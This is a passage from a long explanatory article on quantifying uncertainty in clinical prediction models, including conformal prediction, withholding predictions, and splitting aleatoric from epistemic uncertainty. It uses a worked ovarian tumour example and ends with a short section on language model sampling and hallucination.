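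A simplified calculation for Anna shows the effect. Prevalence in Leuven differs from prevalence in Malmö and Rome by about 0.6 in log odds. Suppose the log odds for a woman with her findings typically differ by that much between Leuven and her own hospital. Her interval then widens from 0.18–0.22 to 0.07–0.45 if the effective sample size is 1,600, and from 0.07–0.46 to 0.04–0.58 if it is 16. Once developers have a reasonable number of patients from Leuven, adding more from there hardly narrows the interval.

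The sceptic is right that the interval assumes Anna's hospital differs from Leuven in the way that Malmö and Rome do, which nobody can fully check. Two hospitals are also far too few to establish the typical difference. The interval is still less misleading than 0.18 to 0.22, which in effect assumes no difference.

Instead of guessing the size of the shift, Anna's surgeon can also ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. Anna's odds would have to fall by a factor of 2.25 for her risk to drop below 0.10. Moving from Leuven to Malmö would lower them by a factor of about 2, and moving to a hospital where 10% of tumours are malignant would lower them by a factor of more than 5. The surgeon therefore shouldn't base the decision on her result without knowing roughly how common cancer is among the clinic's patients. For a woman with an estimate of 0.70, the odds would have to fall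 by a factor of 21, which is more than the factor of about 14 between the 51% prevalence in Rome and the 7% in the ROCkeTS study. Her surgeon could recommend the operation even without knowing the clinic's prevalence, after checking that the staff had measured the tumour as the model requires.

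## The case for sets of possible answers and for withholding a prediction

Anna's surgeon may not want to trust an interval that is valid only if the model has the right form. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption. It turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%, however bad the model is.

*Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023) argues that doctors need this kind of guarantee when a patient asks "Are you sure?" In its example, a model gives a 95% probability that a patient's headache is a migraine. That figure comes only from the model, and a badly trained model can assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis. Conformal prediction checks such figures against past patients with known diagnoses and returns a shortlist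 of possible diagnoses. A short list supports a firm diagnosis, while a long one means the doctor should investigate further. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes modelled intervals because bootstrapping, Bayesian models and dropout rest on different assumptions, so they can give the same patient different intervals, all labelled 95%.

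### From 99 past patients to a cut-off

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, step by step. Suppose the developers have a finished model and 99 women with known diagnoses whose data they did not use to train it. They give each woman a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to her actual diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. A woman with cancer scores 0.10 if the model estimated her risk at 0.90, but 0.80 if it estimated her risk at 0.20.

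For a 10% error rate, the developers sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, since (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If the cut-off is 0.70, a new patient's set contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30. The model gives Anna a probability of 0.80 for a benign tumour and 0.20 for a malignant one, so her set contains only "benign". A woman with a 0.40 risk of malignancy would have both diagnoses in her set.

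This works because of where Anna's score would rank among the other 99 once surgeons know her diagnosis. If nothing sets her apart from the other women, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, her set contains the right answer. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 women is equally probable. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but a new patient from another hospital may not.

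The 90% is also an average over all the groups of 99 women whom the developers might have drawn. With any one group, the long-run rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

A valid set can still be useless. For example, software could ignore the patient, return both possible answers a random 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, and still meet the guarantee. The model and the score determine how informative the sets are. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the classes that several experts had chosen for the same image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

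### "Benign", "malignant" or "either"

For a yes-or-no outcome, the set can only be "yes", "no", "either" or, occasionally, empty. It gives the possible outcomes, not a range for the probability. Anna's set is "benign" whether her estimate of 0.20 has an effective sample size of 16 or 1,600. A woman whose risk is known to be exactly 0.50 gets "either", and more training data would not change that. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer treatment, interprets an ambiguous set as a sign that the measured biomarkers are not enough to predict the patient's response. It recommends closer monitoring or further tests in such cases, rather than a change in treatment.

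A set with one answer can be more misleading. At a risk of 0.20, Anna benefits on average from specialist surgery, but her set contains only "benign", which suggests she shouldn't have it. The method counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, whereas her threshold of 0.10 implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The errors can also fall mostly on women with cancer. In the example, 9 of the 99 women have a diagnosis outside their set. Suppose 37 of the 99 have cancer, and 7 of the 9 errors are among them. The sets then include the true diagnosis for 60 of the 62 women with benign tumours (97%) but for only 30 of the 37 with cancer (81%). *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a similar gap on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays. The standard method's sets included the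 true answer for 90.0% of cases overall, but for 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other.

Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. The cut-off is the 35th smallest score for the 37 women with cancer and the 57th smallest for the other 62. If those scores are 0.88 and 0.55, the set includes "malignant" when the risk is 0.12 or more, and "benign" when it is 0.55 or less.

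| Estimated risk of cancer | One cut-off for everyone | A cut-off for each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | benign | benign |
| 0.12 to 0.30 (Anna) | benign | either |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | either | either |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | either | malignant |
| Above 0.70 | malignant | malignant |

Anna now gets "either", and the sets are guaranteed to include cancer for at least 90% of women who have it. Banerji and colleagues also suggest giving serious conditions extra weight so that they appear in the set even when unlikely. But neither change makes the set a treatment recommendation. A woman with a risk of 0.11 still gets "benign", although her risk is above the threshold for surgery.

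### Why 90% on average is no promise to Anna

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are easy to diagnose and 20 are hard. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the easy patients and 70% of the hard ones, they are right for 76 easy patients and 14 hard ones, or 90 in total. The 90% guarantee holds, but the error rate for the hard patients is 30%, three times what the guarantee would lead them to expect. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a more extreme case, in which a doctor's statements are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. Chakraborti and colleagues, who argue for the method, acknowledge that errors are more likely among people who are rare in the calibration data or whose outcomes vary more.

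Barber and colleagues restate a proof, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee 90% for every individual without assumptions about the population. Continuous measurements make almost every patient unique. Because nobody in the data has exactly Anna's age, tumour size and CA125 level, the data cannot rule out that all women exactly like her have cancer, or that none do. To be safe in both cases, a method has to include each answer at least 90% of the time, so it has to include both at least 80% of the time. For a numerical outcome such as blood pressure, the average interval would be infinitely long.

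Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. They proved that any method that meets it is essentially no better than ordinary conformal prediction with an error rate of 0.5%, which gives very wide intervals.

These results are not a reason to prefer modelled intervals to conformal sets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility proofs for the average outcome among people with the same features. For a yes-or-no outcome, that average is the probability of a yes, so an interval for Anna's own risk also needs assumptions, such as that women with similar findings have similar risks. If that assumption holds, an interval can come close to individual coverage as the data grow.

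### Repairs for known groups and known shifts

Developers who can identify the groups that matter can calibrate separately within each one. If they can recognise the 20 hard patients in advance, separate cut-offs give 90% coverage in both groups, but the hard patients get larger sets. Each group also needs its own past cases. With a 10% error rate and fewer than 9 past cases in a group, everyone in it gets the answer "either". Anna also belongs to many groups, and a guarantee for each group separately does not guarantee the same coverage for patients who share her combination of groups.

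Weighting can help after a covariate shift, when only the mix of patients changes, but developers must know the new mix. Angelopoulos and Bates describe developers who calibrate a model on MRI scans from equal numbers of infants and adults, then use it where only 5% of patients are infants. The developers can restore the guarantee by giving each infant in the calibration data a weight of 0.1 and each adult a weight of 1.9.

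If only the prevalence of the diagnoses has changed, developers can instead use the separate cut-offs for each diagnosis, which remain valid without weighting. Neither method works if the same findings now mean something different.

Real shifts are often harder to correct. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* moved a pancreatic cancer model from one group of patients to another and aimed for 95% coverage. Four conformal methods achieved between 78% and 85%. Coverage was 84.7% both with and without weighting.

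### Venn–Abers intervals

A related method, Venn–Abers prediction, gives a range of probabilities instead of a set of outcomes. The software fits a curve of cancer frequency against the model's score twice, once with the new patient added to the calibration data as not having cancer and once with her added as having it. Neither curve may fall as the score rises. The values of the two curves at her score are the ends of the range. Under exchangeability, the value calculated with her actual diagnosis is calibrated, although nobody knows yet which of the two it is.

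The earlier Model A gave Anna and 199 other women a risk of 0.05, and 10 of the 200 had cancer. If those 200 women are in the calibration data, adding Anna gives a rate of 10/201 if she is counted as not having cancer and 11/201 if she is counted as having it, so her interval runs from 0.050 to 0.055. Like a band around a calibration curve, this interval describes everyone with her score, not just women with both of her findings.

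The Venn–Abers interval is also much narrower than a 95% confidence interval for the same 200 women, which runs from about 0.03 to 0.09. The two Venn–Abers values differ only by the effect of one extra patient, so the gap between them does not measure how far the frequency could vary between samples. A doctor should not read the interval as a range that probably contains the patient's own risk. It is still more useful than a conformal set for Anna's decision, because the surgeon can compare it with a threshold of 0.10.

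### When a system should decline to answer

If a set contains both possible answers, or an interval is very wide, the system could withhold its prediction and refer the case to a person. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical models should be able to output "I don't know", much as doctors ask a colleague about an unusual case. They retrained a heart disease model on 1,000 resampled datasets and compared two patients with estimated risks of 0.55 and 0.65. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.076 for one patient and 0.153 for the other, and they would seek more information about the patient with the larger standard deviation before deciding. When a prediction is withheld, they would still let the doctor see the number, with a clear signal that someone needs to look at the case.

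One way to decide when to withhold a prediction is to assign a penalty to withholding. In the simplest version that Kompa and colleagues describe, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and no answer has a smaller penalty. If that smaller penalty is 0.10, the system should answer only when it gives one outcome a probability of at least 0.90. For Anna, an unneeded operation has a penalty of 1 and a missed cancer has a penalty of 9, so at a risk of 0.20 the average penalty is 0.8 for operating and 1.8 for not operating. If referring her to an expert has a penalty of 0.5, including the expert's own mistakes, referral is the best choice, as it is at any risk between about 0.06 and 0.50.

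That calculation uses only the probability. Other rules use the doubt about it, and they can disagree about the same patient:

- If the system withholds predictions whose interval crosses the threshold, it withholds Anna's when the interval is 0.07 to 0.46 but not when it is 0.12 to 0.32.
- If it withholds when models disagree, the result depends on the pool. Models A and B put her on opposite sides of the threshold, while 50 copies of one model may all agree.
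- If it requires an effective sample size of at least 10, Anna's prediction passes with 16, despite the wide interval.

All three could let her prediction through at a hospital where cancer is much rarer than in Leuven. The rule about crossing the threshold can also withhold predictions when little is at stake. Suppose a woman's risk is 0.11, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.13. Choosing wrongly would leave her worse off by at most 0.3 units on average, which may be less than the burden of another test.

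### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Stricter rules for when to withhold a prediction usually make the remaining predictions more accurate. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* reports this for a model that predicts whether patients will recover from their symptoms after a first episode of psychosis. As the researchers discarded more of the uncertain predictions, accuracy rose but fewer patients received a prediction.

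Accuracy among the answered cases can be a misleading measure of success, though, and a hospital that withholds predictions also needs to count the errors doctors make in the remaining cases. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and the hospital withholds its predictions for the 20 least certain cases, which include 7 of the errors, and leaves them to doctors. The model is now wrong in 3 of 80 cases, so its accuracy has risen from 90% to 96%. If doctors make 5 errors in those 20 cases, the total falls from 10 to 8. But these are hard cases, and if doctors make 8 errors, the total rises to 11.

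A rule tuned on familiar cases may also be too lenient on unfamiliar ones. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a system that accepted its own answer in 32% of cases from the original source, and 97.9% of those answers were right. On images from other devices it accepted only 11.5%, but the error rate among accepted answers still rose from about 2% to 7%. Its conformal sets also contained the right answer less often, in 84.2% of cases compared with 90.4% on the original source.

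In a larger clinical example, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a breast cancer screening system that decides alone only when it is confident and otherwise leaves the mammogram to two radiologists. They used 41,469 screening mammograms taken from 15,522 women between 2003 and 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The data included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

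For each mammogram, the software estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so radiologists receive the cases with a middling probability, whether the doubt comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. According to Healthcare in Europe, the combined strategy recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 for further tests and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, similar to the usual reading by two radiologists. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still read 61.9% of the examinations, so the system handled the other 38% alone.

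This is good evidence that withholding can save work without an obvious loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence about rare mistakes. The most serious error would be to send a woman with cancer home without a radiologist seeing her mammogram, and 34 interval cancers are too few to measure a small change in how often that happens. The old records also can't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the cases that were difficult for the software. In *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the study, Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to establish how much reading time the strategy would save.

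### Who gets no answer

Estimates are less certain for people who are rare in the training data, so a system is more likely to withhold predictions about them. In the kidney injury example, a rule that withheld predictions with wide intervals would do so for a larger share of Asian patients than of White patients. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that leaving such cases to human judgement can amplify existing disparities. If the human decision is worse than the model's, or the referral means a long wait, the burden falls mostly on groups that were already underrepresented in the data.

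Withholding predictions can even make the remaining answers less accurate for such a group. Suppose a model is right for 810 of 900 patients in a large group and 60 of 100 in a small one, and the hospital withholds the least certain predictions as follows.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before withholding | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Right answers withheld | 36 | 30 | 66 |
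| Wrong answers withheld | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Accuracy of remaining answers | 96% | 50% | 92% |

Overall accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, while accuracy in the small group falls by 10. Most of the model's errors in the small group are confident ones, so withholding uncertain predictions there removes mainly correct answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that such disparities can grow even as average accuracy improves, and calls this an "insidious failure mode" because nobody will notice it without checking each group. Withholding could still work well if the model was equally accurate across groups when it answered every case. A hospital should therefore compare the groups' accuracy before it adopts the rule, and afterwards track how often each group gets no answer and what happens to those patients.

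## How large each source is, and whether the sources can be separated

Rules for withholding a prediction usually rely on one measure of uncertainty, such as the width of an interval or the disagreement between copies of a model. How well a rule protects patients depends on how much uncertainty it leaves out. To measure this, Barreñada and colleagues varied the training sample, the modelling choices, the handling of the data and the hospital, first separately and then all together.

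### 59,400 estimates for each woman

The researchers set aside 100 women treated in Leuven, and every model in the study estimated each woman's risk of cancer. The researchers preferred a logistic regression that used six findings: age, tumour diameter, proportion of solid tissue, CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small growths with blood flow.

They then made 33 versions of the modelling. Twenty-seven were logistic regressions that differed in how they treated continuous findings such as age, whether software selected the findings, and whether it shrank the weights. The other six were random forests and XGBoost models. The researchers combined these versions with six ways of handling the data (two definitions of tumour size and three rules for missing CA125 values) and three training hospitals, which makes 594 scenarios. For each scenario they drew 100 training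 samples, so they trained 59,400 models. They did this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. No hospital had enough real patients for the larger samples, so the researchers generated 100,000 artificial patients per hospital, modelled on the real ones.

The table shows two measures, each averaged over the 100 women. The 95% range is the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a woman's estimates. Decision disagreement uses a threshold of 0.10.

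| What varies | Models compared | 95% range, 400 patients | 95% range, 10,000 patients | Decision disagreement, 400 | Decision disagreement, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample, logistic regression | 100 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Training sample, random forest | 100 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Modelling choices | 33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Data handling, logistic regression | 6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
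| Hospital, logistic regression | 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Everything | 59,400 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

More data nearly eliminated the logistic regression's estimation uncertainty but had little effect on the total uncertainty. With 10,000 patients, the range for all sources was 0.06 for one woman and 0.98 for another. An average decision disagreement of 0.11 means that two models picked at random would give conflicting advice to between 11% and 20% of the women, depending on how the disagreement is spread among them. The average AUROC doesn't reveal any of this, because with 10,000 patients it was 0.93 both when only the sample varied and when all sources did.

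Tree-based models gained less from the extra data. Even with 10,000 patients, the range from sampling alone was 0.17 for the random forest and 0.14 for XGBoost. Some of that range may come from differences between training runs, since both methods can use random numbers. The difference between 0.04 and 0.39 is therefore partly due to the choice of models, since 0.04 is for logistic regression and 0.39 is for a pool that includes less stable models.

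The hospital row looks small partly because it compares only three models. If a woman's estimates are roughly normally distributed across hospitals, the 95% range over many hospitals would be about 0.25, more than twice the range over three. Even among these three, a decision disagreement of 0.08 means that one hospital's model disagreed with the other two for about a quarter of the women.

### Which way the limits push the result

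The 59,400 models are not a random sample of what good developers would build. Some scenarios produced clearly weaker models, which push the total up because every scenario counts equally. The lowest AUROC was 0.79 with 400 patients and 0.83 with 10,000, and some models were less useful than operating on everyone. Of the 33 modelling versions, 12 cut each continuous finding into two or four groups, which discards information.

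With 10,000 patients, the 27 regressions had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93, and all were at least slightly more useful than operating on everyone. Their estimates for a typical woman still had a range of 0.11, nearly three times the range from sampling. Weak models inflate the total, but they don't explain why modelling choices matter more than sampling once a regression has plenty of data.

One rule for missing CA125 values probably pushes the total up too. It fills in the median value for patients with the same diagnosis, which a clinic can't do before surgery because nobody knows the diagnosis yet. A third of the models used this rule, and 26 of the 100 test women had no CA125 result. If the researchers also applied the rule to those women, it moved the women's estimates towards the correct diagnosis. That would explain why AUROCs above 0.95 appeared only when the data handling varied.

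Other limits lower the estimated total. All the models used the same six findings, although Pate and colleagues had shown with heart disease that adding predictors can change a person's estimate considerably. The researchers also had to use existing records, which limited how many differences in measurement they could try. They think this led them to underestimate applicability uncertainty.

Using artificial patients probably matters less. When the researchers repeated the study with real patients and samples of 400, the range for all sources was again 0.46, and decision disagreement was 0.11 instead of 0.12. They couldn't do this for the larger samples. The artificial patients for each of the three hospitals are modelled on only about 1,000 real ones, so any chance differences between the three groups of real patients remain, however many artificial patients the software generates. The study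 counts these as differences between hospitals, which makes the hospital figure for 10,000 patients somewhat too high.

Cancer was also common, affecting 49 of the 100 test women. Ranges are usually smaller for rare events because most estimates are close to zero, but even a small range can cross a low threshold.

Weighting the models equally also assumes that the doctor doesn't know where a model came from, though doctors can usually find out. All the test women came from Leuven, but two-thirds of the models were trained on patients in Malmö or Rome. A doctor in Leuven using a model from Leuven faces less uncertainty than the total suggests, and a doctor at a fourth hospital may face more. The study is good evidence that most of the variation remains even with larger samples, but the figure of 0.39 depends on which models are in the pool.

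### Why the ranges do not add up

With 400 patients, the ranges for the four separate sources (using logistic regression where the table gives a choice) sum to 0.70, but the range for all sources together is 0.46. The sum is too high because the sources rarely all push a woman's estimate to an extreme in the same direction. When sources are independent, their variances add up rather than their ranges. If their distributions also have similar shapes, the combined range would be the square root of the sum of the squared ranges, which is 0.36.

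The actual total is higher than 0.36, in part because the sources affect each other. For example, a new training sample changes a random forest's estimates more than a regression's. Because of this, no source has a single correct share of the total. Suppose a regression gives Anna 0.20 if the developers train it in Leuven and 0.30 if they train it in Rome, while a random forest gives her 0.22 and 0.42. Going from the Leuven regression to the Rome forest raises her estimate by 0.22. If the developers change the type of model first, that adds 0.02 and the change of hospital adds 0.20, so the type of model accounts for 9% of the difference. If they change the hospital first, that adds 0.10 and the type of model adds 0.12, which is 55% of the difference.

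Averaging over both orders would attribute about a third to the type of model, but the result would change again if the developers started from another model or added a third type. Pate and colleagues changed their heart disease model in a fixed order, so they measured the large effect of calendar year after adding other predictors. Barreñada and colleagues tried every combination and have released the individual estimates, which other researchers could use to calculate a separate variance for each source and each interaction between sources.

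The problem also arises outside medicine. In their review for physicists, Haußmann and colleagues separate training-run variation, sampling, model bias and distribution shift, but warn that the division is not strict in practice. Changing the amount of data can make training more or less stable, and a model of the wrong form can behave differently in small and large samples.

### Variance within models and between them

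A more common split has only two parts. Researchers train several models, or draw several sets of weights from a Bayesian posterior, and apply a rule called the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within models + variance between models.

The average outcome variance within the models is usually read as outcome uncertainty, and the variance between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally credible models give Anna risks of 0.05 and 0.35. The outcome variance, p × (1 − p), is 0.0475 under the first model and 0.2275 under the second, an average of 0.1375. Each prediction is 0.15 from their mean of 0.20, so the variance between them is 0.0225. The total is 0.16, the same as for a single prediction of 0.20, and 14% of it is epistemic.

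For predictions about categories, many researchers use entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. The entropy of Anna's average prediction of 0.20 is 0.72 bits. The average entropy of the two models' separate predictions is 0.61 bits. The difference of 0.11 bits, or 15% of the total, is the epistemic part.

These parts add up exactly for any set of models, good or bad, so this is no evidence that the labels are right. Fifty copies of the earlier Model A, which gave Anna 0.05, would yield an outcome variance of 0.0475 and an epistemic variance of zero. But 20% of women with her two findings have cancer, so every copy is wrong in the same way, and the correct outcome variance is 0.16.

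### Bias that looks like chance

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. One of their two reasons is that a method that looks only at how much predictions vary can't detect bias, the error that remains in the average prediction after repeated training on new samples.

The bias can end up in the estimate of outcome uncertainty. Suppose a neural network predicts a patient's blood pressure and how much pressures vary among similar patients. Those patients' pressures have a true average of 140 and a standard deviation of 5, but the network predicts 148. The average squared distance of the measurements from 148 is 5² + 8², or 89, so the network learns a standard deviation of about 9.4. Its users will think that these patients' blood pressure is hard to predict, when the extra spread comes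 from the network's error.

Jiménez and colleagues work with numerical outcomes, where this error always makes the outcome look noisier. With yes-or-no outcomes, it can make an individual's outcome look more or less noisy than it is. Model A's variance of 0.0475 for Anna is too low, and the 0.2275 from Model B, which gave her a probability of 0.35, is too high. Both models give an average variance of 0.1375 across all 400 imaginary women, slightly above the correct figure of 0.135. Copies of either model would give the same predictions, so comparing them would show no epistemic uncertainty.

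To demonstrate the problem, Jiménez and colleagues used a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starts. They generated the data from a known curve that swings up and down on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. A correct method would find mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly outcome uncertainty on the right. But the networks all smoothed over the swings, partly because of regularisation (constraints that stop a network from fitting noise). Because their predictions were similar, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low on the left, and their shared error inflated its estimate of the noise. Increasing the data from 100 to 500 points reduced the average bias from 0.147 to 0.100 and the typical spread between the networks from about 0.08 to 0.06, so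 the bias was still larger than the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Their other reason is that common methods capture only part of the variance. The networks in a deep ensemble have different random starts but share one dataset, so the differences between them reflect training-run variation but not the variation between samples. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same curve and trained 10 networks on each. With 100 data points, the variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.041, compared with 0.007 for the ensemble. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. But the missing sampling variation can't explain the whole gap, because training-run variation was the larger of the two parts at almost every point. An ensemble that resampled its training data, as the bootstrap does, did no better.

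The gap was smaller with real data. The researchers divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate samples and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The ensemble captured about two-thirds of the variance across these 500 networks.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with new data or expert knowledge. The advice about bias is sound, since the effect follows from simple arithmetic. The lower bound is less dependable, because with 100 data points, two approximate Bayesian methods gave variances more than 50 times the reference figure. The researchers attribute this to the methods' failure to learn the curve.

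Their argument is also a reason to compare different types of model, as Barreñada and colleagues did. Comparing copies of Model A with each other doesn't reveal a bias they all share, but comparing them with Model B can. Neither comparison reveals errors that all the models share.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue against using the two-part split as the main way of thinking about uncertainty, because researchers use the two words for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, the average uncertainty within current models, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited new data. These can all differ. The entropy split calculates the average uncertainty within current models, which can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty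 that would remain after unlimited new data.

One proposal is to start from a decision and the loss that each mistake would cause, and to define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This makes the choice of measure less arbitrary, because the measure follows from the loss. For predicting a number with squared-error loss, the uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy.

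With the earlier penalties of 1 for an unneeded operation and 9 for a missed cancer, Anna's uncertainty at a risk of 0.20 is 0.8, the expected loss of operating. A larger study that showed whether her risk was 0.05 or 0.35 would reduce this to 0.55, and the reduction of 0.25 is the value of information calculated earlier. A study that showed only whether her risk was 0.15 or 0.25 would not reduce it at all, although 0.0025 would still count as epistemic under the variance split.

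How much uncertainty is reducible also depends on what new information could be obtained. A larger study would leave 0.55, but a perfect test for cancer would leave none, because Anna's tumour is already either benign or malignant. Haußmann and colleagues point out that some other randomness, such as radioactive decay, is irreducible by physical law.

This approach has drawbacks too. Clinicians who use thresholds from 0.05 to 0.40 would calculate different uncertainties for the same woman, so a developer couldn't print one figure for all of them. Someone also has to predict what the new data would show, usually with the model whose reliability is in doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and insist on checking models against outside data. They add that an inaccurate measure can still be useful. In their experiments, the epistemic part of the entropy split estimated long-run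 improvement less accurately than total entropy did, but it was better for choosing which cases to label next.

### Checking the labels against something else

Other researchers keep the split but test whether each part tracks something outside the model. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) did this in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, where the task was to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. They compared the outcome part with how much the ten people who labelled each face disagreed, and the epistemic part with whether the image had been blurred or otherwise corrupted.

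The outcome part had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, where 1 would mean that both ranked the faces in the same order. But the epistemic part had a correlation of 0.59 with the same disagreement, so the two parts were far from separate. The epistemic part also detected even the most heavily corrupted images only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.70. The split was still useful, because using both parts to decide which images to reject kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous but normal faces as using a single score, while rejecting the same share of unfamiliar images. Inoshita and Ueno accept that the parts overlap and claim only that each is more closely related to a different problem.

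*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads texts such as restaurant reviews and estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It uses disagreement between five small models to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and a separate output to estimate aleatoric uncertainty by predicting how much human readers would disagree. On restaurant reviews, that output had a correlation of up to 0.79 with human disagreement, compared with 0.36 for the best rival method. However, the researchers had trained the output on human disagreement, which the rival methods did not learn from. Without that training, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.52, depending on what replaced it.

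Mukherjee and colleagues argue that epistemic and outcome uncertainty can't merge because they come from different parameters. That keeps the calculations separate, but both depend on the same underlying language model and can inherit its errors. On the reviews, epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of only about 0.3 with actual mistakes. The researchers also corrected some of the system's intermediate judgements, such as whether a review praises the service. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when they chose the judgements with the highest outcome uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, and by 6 when they chose those with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

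Neither check is easy to apply to Anna. When several people judge whether a face looks sad, their disagreement is part of what the researchers want to predict. Experts can also disagree about Anna's scan, but the pathologist will make only one diagnosis, which can't show whether her probability was 0.05 or 0.35.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would need a population large enough to measure the right answers directly. The English health records of about 3.9 million patients that Pate and colleagues used might be large enough. Researchers could draw 100 separate samples of 10,000 patients and train several types of model on each sample, ten times each with different random starts. Jiménez and colleagues did something similar with the taxi trips, but with one type of network. Varying the model type, inputs and region as well would show how much each source, and each combination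 of sources, contributes. The remaining records would show how often the event happened in large groups of patients with nearly the same findings.

The researchers would then apply each method to a single sample, as an ordinary developer would, and record its split before looking at the other results. They could compare the reported estimation uncertainty with the actual variance between samples, and the reported outcome uncertainty with the frequencies in the large groups. They could also change one thing at a time. Adding patients should reduce the epistemic part without changing the outcome part, while adding an informative finding should reduce the outcome part. If the outcome part falls when the researchers only add patients or switch to a better type of model, it contained bias. They should check this separately for groups where the models are badly wrong, because a split that is right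 on average could still be wrong for those groups.

If a method passed, doctors could trust its split of the uncertainty for similar models and patients, but not at a hospital that differs in ways the experiment didn't include. The records would also have to identify the outcome correctly, because if doctors often missed a diagnosis, the errors in the records would distort every model and every check. For ovarian tumours, the three hospitals together have only about 3,300 real patients, so researchers would need simulated patients with known risks. The result would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

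## Whether the same account holds for language models

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, returns text instead of a probability. Suppose Anna asks one how many days before her operation to stop taking her blood thinner. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "five" has a probability of 0.60, about 40 of every 100 people who ask the same question will get a different number, often stated just as confidently. Anna's risk calculator would work this way if it told 20 of every 100 women like her that their tumour was malignant and the other 80 that it was benign, without showing any of them the 0.20.

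### What carries over

Estimation, model choice and applicability all have counterparts in language models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a minimum rate of hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) from how often facts appear in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the text. The birthday errors are a case of estimation uncertainty, since a fact that appears once has, in effect, a sample size of one.

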